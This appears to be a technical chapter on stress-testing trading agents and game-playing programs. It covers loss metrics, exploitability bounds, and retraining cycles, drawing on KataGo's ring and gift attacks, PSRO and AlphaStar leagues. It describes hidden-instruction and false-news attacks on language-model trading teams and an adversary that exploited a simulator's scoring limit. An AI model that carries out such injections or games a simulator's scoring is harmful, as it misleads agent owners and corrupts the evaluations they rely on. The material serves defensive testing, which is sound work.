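The formula for the interval works poorly when a few days dominate the total. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws 400 days at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means forms the interval. Neither method can account for a disaster that is missing from the data. If the attack ruins the victim on one day in 500, there is a 45% chance that 400 days contain no such day.

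A bootstrap test can also be set up so that it can't reveal a problem. Yang and Xu used one to check whether their new market maker earned more by ending sessions with a larger one-sided position. They report p-values of 0.504 and 0.501 in comparisons with market makers trained in two other ways, and conclude that there is no evidence of this. However, they resampled each method's results separately, so the resampled differences centre on the observed difference. If the p-value is the share of resampled differences that exceed the observed one, it will be close to 0.5 whatever the data. A valid test would first shift the samples so that the methods have equal average positions. The conclusion is probably still right, since the new market maker ended only about 0.15 units short on average, compared with about 1.5 and 0.5 for the others.

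### Why changed decisions are a poor measure of harm

Na and colleagues also measured how much money each changed decision cost. They gave an account $100,000, replayed the undisturbed decisions for one asset over the quarter, and recorded the final capital. Then they reran the account, replacing only one day's decision with the one made under attack. Each buy invested all the cash, and each sell closed the position. An attempt that failed to change the decision to the target counted as zero.

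| Corrupted role | Attack success rate | Mean change in capital per attempt | Median change per success |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Social-media analyst | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| News analyst | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager changed nearly every decision, but it cost less on average than the attack on the researcher, which succeeded half as often. The median cost is zero because many changed decisions have no effect on the account. A false decision to buy does nothing if the account is already fully invested, and a false decision to sell does nothing if the account holds only cash.

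When a changed decision does matter, whether it hurts the victim depends on how the price moves. Suppose the account holds cash and would have bought on Wednesday, but the attack makes it buy on Monday. The victim loses about $1,000 if the price falls by 1% in those two days, and gains about as much if it rises by 1%.

This also explains how the attack on the trader could raise average capital even though a typical success lost $85. For example, nine losses of $85 and one gain of $3,000 have a median of −$85 but a mean of about +$224. Na and colleagues report that the actual gain also came from a few large days.

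The attacks could be harmful despite the small averages. Each average combines an attack aimed at buying with one aimed at selling, so a loss from false purchases can cancel a gain from false sales. The account also paid no trading costs, which makes attacks that cause frequent trading look less damaging than they are. And a compromised risk manager would probably stay compromised for more than a day.

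Na and colleagues therefore also ran quarter-long attacks intended to make four differently organised teams buy. The table shows each team's return minus the return from buying and holding the same assets, in percentage points.

| How the analysts combine | No attack | False news | Hidden instructions |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Revise after reading each other's reports | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
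| Report to one deciding agent | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Pass reports along a chain | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

Here, too, the success rate doesn't reliably predict the loss. Hidden instructions changed 45% of the open decisions in the chain and 28% in the team that revises its reports, but the revising team lost more, 6.5 points compared with the chain's 4.3.

The voting team lost the most, about 12 points under either attack, but this may have little to do with bad judgement. Without an attack, it rarely traded, so it held mostly cash for much of the quarter. Its 12-point lead over buying and holding suggests that the assets fell. Under attack, the team bought early, rarely sold, and ended up with almost the same return as buying and holding. In a rising market, the same attack with the same success rate might well have made the team money. A tester who wants to know whether an attack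 is harmful therefore needs to try it in both rising and falling markets.

### What each measure of loss hides

Even when a tester measures success in money, the attack that ranks highest depends on how the results are summarised. In the invented table below, the victim would break even without an attack, and the tester runs each attack ten times.

| Attack | Victim's losses | Mean loss | Loss in the worst 10% of runs | Largest drawdown | Adversary's cost per run | Mean loss per unit of cost |
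|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady | 18 in every run | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Rare | 180 in one run, 0 in nine | 18 | 180 | 180 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Temporary | Down 60 by noon, recovered by the close | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Cheap | 3 in every run | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

**Mean loss** treats the steady and rare attacks as equal, although only the rare one could bankrupt a small firm.

**CVaR**, the average over the worst runs, separates them but ignores all the other runs. It is also less precise, because with 1,000 runs a 10% CVaR rests on 100 results and a 1% CVaR on only 10. If the tester calculates CVaR separately with and without the attack, the worst runs may fall on different days, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much the attack changed the result on any particular day. Calculating CVaR on the paired differences instead gives the attack's average effect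 on the days when it did the most damage.

The choice between the mean and CVaR can change which agent looks better. When Yang and Xu tested market makers in a steadily falling market, their new method had a slightly higher mean profit than random training (27.9 against 27.3) but a lower CVaR (14.2 against 15.2). They preferred CVaR to the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its standard deviation, because the standard deviation counts unexpected gains as well as losses, so an unusually large gain can lower the ratio.

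**Maximum drawdown** is the only measure in the table that detects the temporary attack. That attack could ruin a victim that trades with borrowed money if its lender demands repayment at noon. However, drawdown does not measure how often such falls occur, and it tends to grow with the length of the test, so results from one day and one month are not comparable.

**Loss per unit of attacker cost** ranks the cheap attack first, even though it does little damage and might stop working at larger scale. The ratio is also misleading when the adversary makes a profit. If the victim loses 18 and the adversary gains 5, the cost is −5 and the ratio is −3.6, which would rank the most worrying attack last. Reporting the victim's loss and the adversary's result side by side is safer.

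Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Ataiefard and Hemmati measured damage as

(P − P′)/P,

where P is the victim's return without the attack and P′ its return under attack. If the attack turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $200, the formula gives −100%, which looks like an improvement. If it turns a gain of $1 into a loss of $99, the formula gives 10,000%. They also applied the formula to individual steps of 20 milliseconds, where returns close to zero are presumably common. A loss in dollars, with the starting capital stated next to it, avoids these problems.

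### Exploitability and its lower bound

All these measures describe one attack. Exploitability describes the worst possible attack on a policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(a, π) be the adversary's average gain when it uses strategy a against the victim's policy π. Let v* be the value of the game, which is what the adversary would gain if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = maxₐ u(a, π) − v*.

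A best response reaches this maximum. For the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock, v* is zero and the exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

Computing the maximum exactly means working through the whole game, which is impossible in large games such as Go or no-limit poker. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore trained an adversary to approximate the best response. Any trained adversary â is just one of the strategies covered by the maximum, so

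u(â, π) − v* ≤ exploitability(π).

A probe's result is only a lower bound on what an adversary could gain. The tester estimates the probe's gain from a limited number of runs, so the lower end of the confidence interval is the safer figure to report.

Poker shows how loose the bound can be. An older method, local best response, looks only a short way ahead. It picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming nobody will bet again in that hand (*OpenHoldem*, 2020). The table shows how much different attacks won from Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit poker, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

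| Attack | Gain per hand |
|:---|---:|
| Local best response that can only fold or call | 522 |
| Local best response with 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| Trained adversary of Timbers and colleagues | 1,259 |
| Local best response with 56 bet sizes, no betting in the first two rounds | 3,763 |
| Local best response with two bet sizes, no betting in the first two rounds | 4,020 |

The largest gain is nearly eight times the smallest. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, because the forced bets alternate between half a big blind and one big blind. A tester who had tried only the first attack would have concluded that Slumbot was safer than folding every hand, but the last attack wins more than five times as much from Slumbot as a player would lose by always folding.

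Forbidding early bets made the attack much stronger, probably because it assumes that nobody will bet again, which is least accurate early in a hand. An adversary with more options can therefore miss a weakness if it searches them badly. A tester of trading agents could likewise train some adversaries that may act only in the last half hour, or only with one order size.

An adversary's win rate also depends on how it is trained. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing itself. At first, their adversary won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. When they trained it against a weakened opponent and then increased the opponent's search in stages, its win rate rose to about 90%.

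The adversary won 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost to it less often was clearly the weaker player, winning only 23% of games between the two versions. A strong player can still be easy to exploit, but these results are weak evidence about which version is safer, because a change in training moved the adversary's win rate by much more than the 20-point gap between them.

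A low exploitability score also applies only to the game the tester defined. Yang and Xu report that two kinds of trained market maker were close to equilibrium in their training games, but one had much worse results in the worst 10% of runs in several other markets.

### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the victim is robust or because the search was too weak. If the adversary does no harm in 1,000 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs. More runs would tighten that bound, but it would still apply only to this adversary. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on attacks that reword text, recommends reporting the search procedure along with a failed attack and not treating the failure as evidence of general robustness.

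A tester can check whether the search was strong enough by running it on a victim with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues first tested their adversary on simple opponents for which they knew or could estimate the best possible result. Against a random player in two-player limit poker, it captured about 90% of the possible gain, compared with 65% for local best response. With trading agents, the tester can plant a weakness, for example by making a copy of the victim sell everything whenever the order-book imbalance exceeds 0.9. If the adversary doesn't discover this rule, its failure against the real victim is only weak evidence that the victim is robust.

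The adversary's progress during training is also informative. If its results were still improving when the search budget ran out, the search stopped too soon. Timbers and colleagues compared two players with almost the same exploitability in a small poker game, one that always folds and one that follows a more complex strategy. Their adversary found the complex player harder to exploit. A rival with little practice might therefore beat one policy and not another, even if a perfect adversary would gain the same from both.

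*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, gives another check. If an attack succeeds less often when its budget grows, it is probably flawed, because an adversary could always use less than the full budget. Na and colleagues' results include such cases. When they raised the share of posts with hidden instructions from 10% to 40%, the success rate for buying dropped from 24.0% to 19.1%, though it was 26.8% at 80%. For Microsoft, false articles succeeded in 55% of cases at a share of 10% but only 36% at 80%. Some of this is noise, since the Microsoft rates are based on just 22 decisions. But the attacks also followed a fixed recipe and were not optimized for the larger budget, so the rates at 80% probably underestimate what an adversary could achieve with that budget.

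### Losses that no policy could have avoided

Exploitability is measured relative to v*, the result of perfect play, which nobody knows in a real market. Comparing with v* excludes losses that any policy would suffer. For example, if an adversary buys heavily and pushes up the price, an agent that must buy 1,000 shares by the close will pay more, however good its policy is.

A victim's weakness is the gap between its result and the best result that a policy can guarantee against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that guaranteed result is zero, so a player who favours rock and loses 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper has a weakness of 0.25. Comparing the victim with the best reply to the adversary, chosen in hindsight, sets the standard too high. Always choosing scissors would win 1 point a round here, which would put the weakness at 1.25, but that policy loses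 every round to an opponent who switches to rock.

In trading, the tester can use a simple reference policy with a calculable worst case. If an agent starts with only cash and may stay out of the market, doing nothing guarantees a profit of zero, so any trading loss under attack is avoidable in principle. Many agents don't have that choice, because they must complete an order or keep quoting prices.

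To continue the invented example, suppose a cautious rule earns 90 when undisturbed and at least 78 under any attack within the budget. The victim earns 70 under attack, and a better adversary might reduce that further. At least 8 of the victim's loss of 30 is then an exploitable weakness, because the cautious rule would earn at least 8 more. The other 22 may or may not be avoidable.

This reasoning works only if the 78 comes from a calculation. If it is the worst result a trained adversary could achieve against the cautious rule, the rule's true worst case may be lower, and the advantage of 8 could disappear.

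## Retraining on what the tests found, and testing again

When a probe succeeds, the obvious repair is to retrain the agent on the attack until the attack stops working. This often takes little effort and often works, but the repaired agent may still fail against a slightly different attack. In Go, where researchers have studied this cycle of attack and repair extensively, defended programs that beat the known attack still lost to newly trained adversaries.

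### From a failure to a repair

The tester starts by reproducing the failure, first with the original random seeds and then with new ones. Saving exact copies of the agent and the adversary lets the tester rerun the same attack after every later change.

The tester finds the cause of a loss by changing one thing at a time. For example, if hiding a hostile trader's orders from the agent cuts its daily loss from $800 to $100, about $700 of the loss came from the agent seeing those orders.

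Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the policy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained one adversary that began its games against KataGo by passing. When the adversary played black, KataGo could have won at once by passing too, because white gets extra points for moving second, but a setting that makes KataGo cautious about passing kept it from doing so. Changing the setting stops the attack when the adversary plays black, although the researchers think a new adversary would have found another way to win.

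If misleading orders are the cause, the owner can filter the agent's input, for example by ignoring any order less than two seconds old. The adversary then has to leave its orders in the book longer, and somebody may fill them. The filter also hides genuine new orders, so the agent reacts more slowly to real demand.

A position limit caps the loss from a bad decision, though it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. An agent that holds 1,000 shares at $50 loses $1,000 if the price falls by 2%. With a limit of 200 shares, it loses $200.

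Retraining makes sense when a better policy could have avoided the loss. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a card player's possible actions. In Leduc, a very small version of poker, a learning player's reward fell from +0.13 before the attack to −1.9. During 15,000 more training episodes under the attack, the reward moved between −1.2 and −2.1 and didn't recover. A trading agent whose sell orders don't reach the exchange has a similar problem. It needs a second connection or a smaller position, and more training won't provide either.

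Owners of agents built on language models often rent the model and can't retrain it, so filters and limits may be the only repairs they can make. These can be enough. For example, a check against the trading records would have caught the falsified holdings.

### How much training to spend on attacks

An agent that trains only on attacked episodes may get worse at ordinary trading. Tseng and colleagues trained the Go program KataGo on mixtures with 25% to 99% ordinary data and settled on 90%. KataGo's ordinary play often became much weaker with 80% or less, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly with 95% or more.

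To get that share of the data, they made 82% of the games ordinary ones. In an ordinary training game, KataGo plays itself and learns from both sides' moves, but against an adversary it learns only from its own. If s is the share of ordinary games, their share of the data is

2s / (2s + 1 − s) = 1.64/1.82 ≈ 0.90.

In a market simulator, an attacked day usually contains as many of the agent's decisions as an ordinary day, so a 90% share of the data means 90% of the days. The right share for a trading agent may be quite different, and the way to find it is to test several mixtures briefly.

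Nine rounds of training on attacks made KataGo somewhat weaker. It lost 66% of its games to the version it started from, although it remained far stronger than any human.

For a trading agent, the equivalent check is to run the old and repaired versions on the same attack-free days. If the old version earns 100 a day and the repaired one earns 97, the repair costs 3 a day. If it also saves 60 on each day with an attack, it breaks even when attacks occur on about one day in 20.

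### Adding adversarial examples to the data

The simplest training scheme adds examples of the attack to the agent's training data. Against altered data, it works as follows:

1. The program takes a true observation and uses the agent's current weights to calculate a harmful change.
2. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation.
3. The simulator works out the reward from the true prices, so the agent pays for being misled.
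4. The training algorithm updates the weights, and the program calculates a new change for the next observation.

Each training update shifts the gradients, so old adversarial examples gradually become less effective and the program has to recalculate its changes to the observations. A single-step attack adds about one gradient calculation per observation, and a ten-step attack adds about ten.

To train the agent against a hostile trader, the tester can save the market states that came just before a failure and start some training episodes from them. The agent then faces those situations far more often than it would by chance. This takes little compute because the hostile trader doesn't have to run during training, but the saved states must include its unfilled orders, which will no longer change in response to the agent.

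The main risk is that the agent learns to resist only the attack it was retrained on. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guaranteed robustness, describes how this happened with image classifiers. Researchers trained classifiers on single-step attacks, so attackers developed multi-step ones. Researchers then developed a new defence, which attackers also broke.

### Alternating between victim and adversary

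Alternating training is meant to prepare the victim for the next attack. The developer trains the victim against a frozen adversary, then freezes the victim and trains the adversary against it, and repeats.

The attack side takes most of the compute. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the victim and 18 times as many, 5,114, to train adversaries. (A GPU-day here is one day of computing on a V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor.) Some rounds of defence took only 8 to 12 GPU-days, while every round of attack took at least 238.

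The victim also has to be able to learn from the adversary's attacks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that ordinary adversarial training failed in the games tested because agents learned to sabotage themselves. A modified method that prevents self-sabotage produced more robust policies. In a market, an adversary with unlimited money could buy every share for sale, which would stop all trading and teach the victim nothing. Limiting the adversary's losses helps prevent this.

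In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models that trained against a learning attacker became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions in tests kept out of training. But some attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the models training against them saw little variety. *CHASE* (2026) retrained a language model over three rounds and measured harmful answers under five attacks not used in training. The average harm score fell from about 0.48 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115, so each round after the first brought about half the improvement of the one before. Because the five attacks did not adapt to the defence, the levelling-off might mean only that the model is nearly safe from those five, and a new attacker could still do well.

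Alternating training can also cycle without making progress. In the invented example below, each number is the victim's average daily loss in dollars. Version 1 of the victim trained against adversary 1, version 2 against adversary 2, and so on.

| Victim | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 1 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Version 2 | 15 | 5 | 55 |
| Version 3 | 58 | 10 | 5 |

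The latest version looks safe against the most recent adversary but can no longer handle adversary 1. If the next adversary rediscovers adversary 1's attack, retraining will have to fix a problem it had already fixed. Testing only version 3 against adversary 3 would have missed this weakness, so the tester needs the whole table.

Tseng and colleagues made the same comparison with their Go programs and found no such circle, because each victim generally beat the earlier adversaries too. This is probably because the victim's training data still included games from every earlier round, which the researchers say they had not planned. A trading agent that discards old episodes to save memory wouldn't have this protection.

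### A growing population of opponents

The most direct protection against forgetting is to keep the old opponents and train against all of them. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) set out a general version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Start each side with one or more policies.
2. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average results in a table.
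3. Work out how often each side should use each of its policies if no others existed. In the standard version, this mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. For each side, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2. Stop when new policies no longer gain anything.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once all three are in the population, the equilibrium uses each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mix on average. Training against only the latest opponent would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

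PSRO ends with a mixture of policies, so the owner of a trading agent would have to pick one at random each day or train a single network to imitate the mixture. Filling in the table also takes more simulation as policies are added. Ten victims and ten adversaries make 100 pairings, which at 1,000 simulated days each require 100,000 simulated days on top of the training. Adding one policy to each side requires another 21 pairings.

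DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of this sort (Vinyals et al., 2019). Its main agents played against frozen copies of past players, and more often against the copies that beat them. One way to do this is to weight each opponent by (1 − w)², where w is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent that the agent beats half the time then gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time.

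The league also contains exploiters, which do not need to be good all-round players. Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters are trained to find strategies that the whole league handles badly. Exploiters occasionally restart from an earlier network, which helps them find different attacks. The main agents then train against frozen copies of the exploiters. This method requires training several networks at once, most of which are used only for practice.

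A trading league could also include hand-written programs, such as a spoofer or a trader that always follows the trend. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does something similar in poker. Its agent trains against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too cautious.

Training against a variety of opponents doesn't guarantee a safe policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of several competitive training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each trained policy and let a new opponent practise against it until the opponent stopped improving. The new opponents eventually won more than half their games against the policies from every method.

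### What happened to the defences in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to resist the ring attack, in which the adversary surrounds and captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. They started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written examples of the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples.

The retraining worked against the original adversary. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. Wang and colleagues, who had discovered the attack, then trained their adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search per move.

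Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks and tested two defences of their own. The table gives their results and the earlier result. The last column compares the compute used for the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used for the victim.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing cost |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
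| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
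| Nine rounds of alternating training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**KataGo's own training.** The gift attack does not involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. A tester who always starts from the last successful adversary is less likely to find an attack this different.

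In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the retrained ring attack to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing power used for the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to make larger rings and won most of its games.

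In alternating training, each new version of the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, provided it used some search. The final version beat all eight adversaries used in its training, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games to the ninth. All nine used ring attacks, but the groups inside the ring differed in shape and size. These variations are minor to a human, and an amateur can stop nearly all of them by capturing the inner group first.

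The training did give some protection. The separately trained ring attack in the table won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, and the ninth adversary never matched the original adversary's 97% win rate against undefended KataGo.

**A new kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it seemed plausible that the network failed to recognise large rings as a whole. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Their adversary took more compute to train than this victim because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, so the 467% is not a sign of robustness.

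In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported better results from a network that alternates the two designs. On 24 games from the original attack, it lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they did not train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's own defence reduced the success of known attacks by more than this and still lost to the next attack.

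KataGo has since adopted transformers itself, according to AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games. Its announcement describes stronger play, but that is not evidence of resistance to attack.

### Learning beside a robust agent

Training against an adversary takes a lot of resources, and an agent might be able to become robust without it by learning beside one that has already done it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) compared the two routes. Agent A learned in a market where an adversary controlled volatility and the flow of orders. Agent B1 never met that adversary but learned while competing with a frozen copy of A. The researchers then tested each agent alone.

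| Agent | Profit in fixed market | Profit with adversary |
|:---|---:|---:|
| A (direct exposure) | 506 | 626 |
| B1 (indirect exposure) | 437 | 539 |

The table gives little support for the researchers' conclusion that B1 gained some of A's robustness but not all of it. They say B1 fell short because A earned about 16% more in the adversary's market, but A's lead was about the same in the fixed market. Both agents also earned over 20% more with the adversary present than without it. The adversary had trained to hurt a different market maker that followed a fixed rule, and its market apparently just offered these two agents more trades.

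The simulator's design suggests a simpler reason for A's lead. It divides incoming orders between market makers according to how attractive their quotes are, so a market maker on its own gets nearly all the orders whatever prices it quotes. A's quotes averaged 2.48 from the mid price and B1's averaged 2.10. Their inventories varied by the same amount, and they had the same number of steps without trades. A therefore seems to have made much the same trades at better prices. B1 had learned to quote closer to the mid price because it had a competitor. When the two traded together, B1 earned 275 and A earned 193.

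Training a third agent beside a market maker that had never been exposed to the adversary would show whether any of A's robustness passed to B1. All the agents would also need to be tested in a market that actually worsens their performance.

Training A directly on difficult market conditions did not protect it from a hostile competitor. When Wang and colleagues trained another market maker, B2, to minimise A's profit, A earned only 81. Sharing the market explains some of that loss, since two copies of B1 competing with each other earned about 220 each, half of what one earned alone, but A lost far more than half. An owner who fears hostile traders as well as bad markets has to train and test against both.

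### Three ways that retraining can mislead

**The agent memorises one attack.** It does almost perfectly against the adversary from training but poorly against a close variation, as with the rings of different shapes. Held-out adversaries, which play no part in the agent's training and start from different points or use different order sizes, can check for this. At least some of them must train against the repaired agent, since an old adversary may fail only because it learned to beat a different one. In *GPT-Red*, successful attacks did not always work on other models because the attacker had adapted to its particular opponent.

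**The agent hardly trades.** It loses less under attack, but it also earns less in calm markets. Some common measures make this look like good risk management. When A competed with B2, its inventory varied about a fifth as much as when it was alone, and its Sharpe ratio fell only from 1.75 to 1.64. But its profit fell by 84%, because it got just 16% of the trades. The tester should therefore compare profit, trading volume and the distance of the quotes from the mid price before and after the repair, in calm markets as well as under attack.

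**The agent learns the simulator's faults.** This can happen when the adversary exploits them first. While training the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues noticed that their adversary was dragging out games to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Counting such games as losses for the adversary cut the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than any ordinary loss cut it to zero. A trading adversary might push up the price just before the episode ends, so that the simulator overvalues the adversary's remaining shares. A victim trained against it would learn to defend against the simulator's accounting error.

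This failure shows up as an improvement that appears in one simulator but disappears in another. The tester should therefore run the repaired agent in a second simulator built on a different principle. The tester should also train a new adversary there, because an adversary trained in the first simulator may depend on the same faults.

### When to stop

The owner should set a stopping rule before the first repair, or they will be tempted to stop at the first good result. Tseng and colleagues offer a useful measure for the target, defining robustness as the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games. Testers can't establish that minimum, because a method that needs less may always exist, but the computing power used in any successful attack is an upper limit on it.

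For a trading agent, the owner can choose a tolerable loss, say $500 a day, and a search budget larger than a serious rival could afford. After each repair, the tester trains several new adversaries that know about the repair. The cycle can stop when all of these conditions hold:

- No new adversary costs the agent more than $500 a day in either simulator, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
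- The adversaries' results levelled off before the search budget ran out.
- All the saved adversaries from earlier rounds still fail.
- In calm markets, the agent's profit and trading volume are within 5% of what they were before the repairs.

An agent can still pass a round by luck. In the Go study, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made their victims look safe, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those victims. If a weak agent has a 20% chance of passing each round, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The tester should therefore train a final set of adversaries after the agent has passed. If one of them succeeds, the tester should continue the repairs and train a new final set after the next pass.

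The number of searches in that final set limits what the owner can claim. If m independent searches all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is

1 − 0.05^(1/m).

This is 45% for five searches, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. After ten failures, the owner can say that ten searches, with the stated powers and budget, found no attack costing more than $500 a day in either simulator. The agent may still be vulnerable to a rival with a larger budget, a different search method or powers outside the threat model.

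The owner also needs a rule for when to stop retraining. The adversary that won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network took 3,378 GPU-days of compute in total. After another year of work on KataGo's defences, an adversary that took 3,671 GPU-days won 75% of its games against the newest network. If a trading agent still takes about as little compute to attack after several repairs, the owner should stop retraining and lower the agent's position limit until the worst attack found costs no more than the firm can afford.
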